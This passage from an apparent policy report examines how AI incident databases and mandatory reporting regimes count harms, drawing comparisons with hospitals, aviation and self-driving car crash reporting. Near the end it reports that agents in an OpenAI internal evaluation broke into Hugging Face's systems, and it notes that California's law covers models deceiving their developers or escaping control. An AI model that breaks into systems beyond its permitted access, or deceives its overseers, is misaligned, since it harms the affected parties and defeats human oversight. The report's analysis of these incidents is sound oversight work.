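Exposure tripled while the rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, so harmful conversations increased by about two thirds. The Monitor's matches grew 9.6 times, so the number of entries per harmful conversation must have risen almost sixfold. On these estimates, the growth in entries came more from coverage and duplication than from an increase in harmful conversations.

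The estimates rest on several large assumptions:

- OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The study applies this to every month of both years and to every other chatbot.
- It works out the number of American users from ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers, its share of web traffic and the roughly 18 per cent of its users who are in the United States. This gives 34 million weekly users across all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
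- It assumes that all chatbots responded badly as often as ChatGPT did in OpenAI's own tests, which was about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption. The researchers calculated harmful conversations by multiplying all relevant conversations by these percentages, so they assumed the fall in the rate rather than measuring it. They based it on OpenAI's report that its newer models did better on conversations the company had chosen as challenging. If a third of the 2025 conversations had been with other companies' chatbots, and 60 per cent of those had still been harmful, there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations and the rate would have fallen by only 30 per cent.

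Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, their model gave a 59 per cent chance that exposure was rising while the rate fell, a 10 per cent chance that both were rising, and a 32 per cent chance that the data were inconclusive.

The same pattern appears in federal crash reports for self-driving cars, which companies must file by law, so media attention hardly affects them. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, based mainly on milestones Waymo publicised. Still, the case shows that even a compulsory count can nearly double while reported crashes per mile fall.

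### Whether stable biases cancel out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that imperfect data can still show trends because stable biases cancel out when comparing one period with another, provided the measurement method stays fixed. The arithmetic is correct. If the database in the invented example had picked up 2 per cent of harms in both years, its entries would have risen from two to three, matching the actual 50 per cent increase in harm. An analyst would still need exposure figures to learn that the rate of harm had fallen.

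But the probability that an incident is recorded seldom stays fixed, partly because journalists' interests change. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that reports about self-driving vehicles grew rapidly after 2018 while coverage of robot accidents declined, and it attributes this to journalists shifting their attention towards subjects such as predictive policing. Fewer robot accidents could have produced the same pattern, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The sixfold rise in Monitor entries per harmful chatbot conversation is a rough figure, but it also suggests that attention to a subject can change a great deal within a year.

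Collection methods also change. The Monitor used older machine-learning techniques to find and classify incidents until November 2024, when it switched to language models. The OECD has been relabelling the older entries with the new method to make them consistent. That should remove old entries that don't belong, but it can't add events that the earlier software missed. Any comparison between 2022 and 2025 therefore spans the change in method. Running both methods on the same few months of news would show how much of the growth is due to the change.

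The AIID's intake depends heavily on how much time one editor has, so the chance that an incident gets recorded can change without any announcement. Counts for the newest months are also incomplete because some reports arrive late. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and the reports about it. For deepfakes since 2021, the typical delay was only a day, but some reports came months later, so they multiplied the latest month's count by as much as five to compensate. A drop at the end of a chart may therefore disappear six months later, once the late reports are included.

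### When a count gives a minimum

A count can still set a lower bound on harm, because there can't be fewer harms than the database has correctly recorded. Mengesha and colleagues use counts this way, arguing that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting will usually stay below the true total. They are probably right for most kinds of harm, but only if somebody has read the entries.

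One study used a language model to search the AI Incident Database (AIID) and estimate how many harms each matching incident involved. The model found 12 incidents involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries that described general patterns, one of them an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. For 2024, the model found six incidents of wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error and estimated between 15 and 71 arrests, whereas the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases that year. The union's list is surely incomplete too, but those six entries need checking before anyone quotes 15 as a minimum.

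A count is a sound minimum only if its entries describe separate events, in the right place and period, with good evidence both that harm occurred and that AI played a part in it. The Monitor's 77 matches don't meet that standard as a count of people harmed. The three individual cases come much closer, although some cases of this kind rest on allegations in lawsuits.

Three cases may be enough for a policymaker to justify an investigation, or to answer a company that says such an incident has never happened, but they don't show how large the problem is. Two minimums also can't establish a trend, because "at least one" in 2024 and "at least three" in 2025 would both be true if the real number had fallen from 50 to 20.

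## Whether mandatory reporting does better and makes the databases unnecessary

Companies hold much of the evidence that news-based databases lack, and they volunteer very little of it. In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed a hybrid system in which the law would require companies to report certain incidents to a government agency or another independent body. Companies could volunteer incidents that the law didn't cover, and members of the public could report harms too, much as they now submit articles to the AIID. An independent agency would investigate the most serious cases.

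The public channel matters because legislators can't list every kind of harm in advance. To make the records comparable, CSET later drew up a standard set of details for each report, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected.

Shaffer Shane made a similar case in Britain in *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. The paper argues that the government should learn of novel harms through a reporting system rather than the news. It recommends starting with the government's own use of AI in public services, which is sensible because ministers can order departments to report without a new law. Regulators and experts would then identify the worst gaps, and the technology department would build the capacity to investigate, perhaps with a pilot database. The paper itself uses news data, opening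 with a count of more than 10,000 incidents recorded by news outlets.

A reporting duty mainly changes disclosure, one of the six filters between a harm and a database. It can't make a company notice a harm or recognise that AI caused it, and it adds a new limit because companies only have to report what meets the law's definition.

### Testing CSET's comparisons

Dixon and Frase's most striking evidence comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory reporting system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the voluntary system of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the state.

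The figures come from *Lessons Learned from the Evolution of Mandatory Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2005), a paper from New York's own health department. The Joint Commission wanted reports of events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while New York's list also included less serious complications, such as some blood clots and infected wounds. The 11,028 can't be the full total, because the New York State Department of Health's *New York Patient Occurrence Reporting and Tracking System Report* gives about 30,000 reports a year. It is presumably a more serious subset, which would make the comparison fairer than the difference in definitions suggests, but still not equal.

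Comparing the same types of event gives a safer answer. In 1999, accredited hospitals filed at least as many reports with 15 states that required them as with the Joint Commission in every category examined, including surgery on the wrong patient. Mandatory reporting therefore probably does produce more reports, but the ratio of 63 to one is not a reliable measure of its effect.

When New York's health department checked a small group of hospitals, it found that they still left out most of the events they were supposed to report. The department compared their reports with their discharge records, and nurses reviewed the patients' charts. In early 2001 the hospitals had reported 24 per cent of the relevant blood clots, 29 per cent of the heart attacks and 12 per cent of the wound infections. The department showed them the results and told them to find the missing cases. For the rest of the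 year, they reported 88, 47 and 83 per cent.

*Using administrative data to improve compliance with mandatory state event reporting* (2002) describes a similar search at one hospital. Staff had reported 211 cases among 5,500 records that looked likely to contain a reportable event. Reviewers found 213 reportable events in 560 records. A legal duty to report seems to work much better when someone can compare the reports with an independent record, and most AI systems have no such record.

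Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with making surgery safer. Analysis of operations on the wrong patient or body part led to new protocols in 2001, and these errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. But the department's January 2004 newsletter gives 18 for 2002, perhaps because of late reports or recoding. It also shows a jump from 23 in 2000 to 35 in 2001. The protocols may well have helped, but the counts are too small and unstable to show it.

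CSET also compares car crash counts before and after reporting became mandatory. Between 2016 and 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance, according to Dixon and Frase. In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes, and from then until May 2023 it recorded 522.

The date is wrong, and correcting it strengthens CSET's case. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on driver assistance lists 392 crashes by 15 May 2022, and the companion *Summary Report* (2022) on automated driving lists the other 130. The reports arrived in under a year, not two. But the 130 crashes don't belong in a comparison with driver-assistance investigations, because they involved cars designed to drive themselves and 108 of them had no reported injuries.

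Dividing the remaining 392 by CSET's 42 doesn't show how many crashes NHTSA used to miss, because the 392 are reports and the 42 are investigations. A regulator can receive hundreds of reports without sending investigators to each crash. Claims Journal reported on an earlier NHTSA list of 30 Tesla crashes under review by the agency's Special Crash Investigations programme, and CSET's 42 probably belong to the same series.

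The order was still useful. Before it, NHTSA depended on limited and inconsistent sources, including the media and owner complaints. One of the new reports revealed a crash by a prototype self-driving car that led to a recall of its software.

### What aviation has

After a serious air accident, the National Transportation Safety Board sends trained investigators to find the cause. They have flight recorder data from before the crash, whereas an AIID editor usually has newspaper articles. The board can recommend changes but can't impose them. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can also confidentially report dangerous situations, including those that caused no harm. The industry keeps totals of flights and hours flown, so analysts can turn accident counts into rates.

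Some of this would transfer to AI. Dixon and Frase suggest that systems could automatically save a technical "snapshot" during an incident, though companies would worry about trade secrets. An equivalent of flight totals would be harder to get, because AI companies now mostly keep their usage figures private.

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight have reporting systems beyond independent databases. This supports the case for official AI reporting, although an industry's use of a system doesn't prove that it works.

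Their aviation material also shows that reporting doesn't always have to be mandatory. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. By one estimate, its systems received reports of 91 per cent of commercial aircraft collisions with wildlife, although that reporting is mainly voluntary. New York's hospitals did far worse, even though the law required them to report. But pilots have little reason to hide a collision with wildlife, whereas a hospital that reports an infection may fear a lawsuit.

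Wei and Heim explain why one reporting system rarely works for both learning and punishment. People report candidly when they don't expect the report to harm them, but a regulator needs to be able to penalise companies that cause harm. A country might therefore need separate systems, one for learning from confidential reports and another for enforcement. CSET's hybrid has this problem if the same agency receives every kind of report.

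### Medical devices and cars

Even mandatory reports can reveal little about risk, as with medical devices. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) describes MedWatch, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) programme, as requiring certain parties to report. For devices, these include manufacturers and hospitals. Yet the FDA warns against using device reports to estimate how often harm occurs, or to compare rates over time or between devices, because many events go unreported and the agency lacks figures on how often people use each device.

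AI could make the first of these problems worse. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor may miss it too, and whoever finds the cancer a year later may blame the doctor or nobody. The manufacturer may then never learn that its software failed, in which case it can't report the failure.

NHTSA gives similar warnings in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Cars that transmit detailed data to their manufacturer also generate more reports than cars whose manufacturer waits for the owner to call, so a company can look more dangerous because it collects more data about its crashes.

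The reporting rules also became narrower in June 2025, when NHTSA added a damage threshold for minor self-driving crashes and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. This change may explain some of the fall in reported self-driving crashes per mile that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025.

### What the law now requires

Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, and China's duty concerned illegal content. California and New York have since passed laws for developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose systems.

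| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports |
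| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Exempt from public-records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | DIGIT, a new state office | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

Both EU articles concern serious incidents. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those duties take effect.

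California's *SB 53* covers "critical safety incidents". These include tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it, if someone dies or is injured as a result. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The emergency office will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in 2027.

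New York's 72-hour standard deadline is the shortest of the four, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts it with the tiered deadlines elsewhere. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to the law's focus on the money and computing power used to train a model. They would base the rules on how independently a system acts, which tools it uses and where people deploy it. A cheap model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than an expensive one that only answers questions.

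### How the Hugging Face breach became public

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The AI Incident Database dates the breach to 11 July. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

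GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet their threshold for mandatory reporting. This is unsurprising, since most of the state's definition concerns death, injury or catastrophe. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation of such an incident or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

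The public therefore learned about the breach because two companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI published its statement ten days after the breach, within the 15 days California's law would have allowed had it applied. Each company also chose how much detail to give. Forlini (2026) contrasts the two accounts in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

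The AIID records the breach as Incident 1604, with 12 reports, including statements from both companies. Anyone can read that entry, so in this case the news-based database has been more useful to the public than either legal regime. But its editors also depended on voluntary disclosure, and would probably have had nothing to record if both companies had kept quiet. Matias and Zhang write that other developers soon identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

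GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and rules about which data developers must preserve. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that come forward. These proposals fit the Hugging Face case well, though a broad definition of a near miss could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports.

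### Whether the databases are still indispensable

The Federation of American Scientists has argued that the US government lacks an adequate resource for tracking AI incidents. A broader claim is that the databases will remain indispensable despite the new laws, because the reporting duties are narrow, the public sees few of the reports and most uses of AI fall outside the rules.

Reporting duties are narrow today, but legislators could widen them. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, includes incident reporting and would override some state law, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Even after a law passes, reports can be slow to follow. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

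The EU's delayed rules could eventually cover harms that journalists miss. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so if a model unlawfully discriminated against people in certain postcodes, its provider would have to report the breach once it learned of it. Someone would still need to notice the pattern, but the provider and the lender are much better placed to do so than a rejected applicant or a volunteer reading the news.

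Secrecy is a policy choice and would be easier to change. NHTSA already publishes crash-by-crash files after removing personal details and confidential business information. Hospital reporting gives some reason to doubt the usual objection, that publishing reports would lead to lawsuits. Rosenthal (2007), in *Advancing Patient Safety Through State Reporting Systems*, found that most states with hospital reporting systems released combined data and that Minnesota published figures for individual hospitals. There was no evidence that anyone had used data from the state systems to bring malpractice claims. AI companies might face different risks, particularly if a report revealed a security weakness, so regulators would probably need to delay or redact some reports.

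The premise that most uses of AI fall outside the rules is the hardest to overturn. A law can cover more companies, but a criminal who clones someone's voice to steal money won't file an incident report. Developers of open models, which people can download and run on their own computers, often can't see what users do with them. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy a model. That would help with mistakes by legitimate companies, but evidence of fraud and abuse would still come mainly from victims, police and journalists.

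So for now, the databases remain essential as a public record across many uses of AI. They don't catch everything the laws miss, because a harm can get no news coverage and also be too small for the law to require a report. They also aren't essential in every field. For example, NHTSA's files are the better starting point for counting self-driving crashes in the United States.

Official reports could also improve the databases instead of replacing them. Wei and Heim describe a directory of dam failures and other safety incidents that combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. The AIID has much less support from industry and government, and most of its top contributors come from civil society. But its editors already attach lawsuits and regulators' inquiries to existing incidents, and they could do the same with company reports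 if governments released them.
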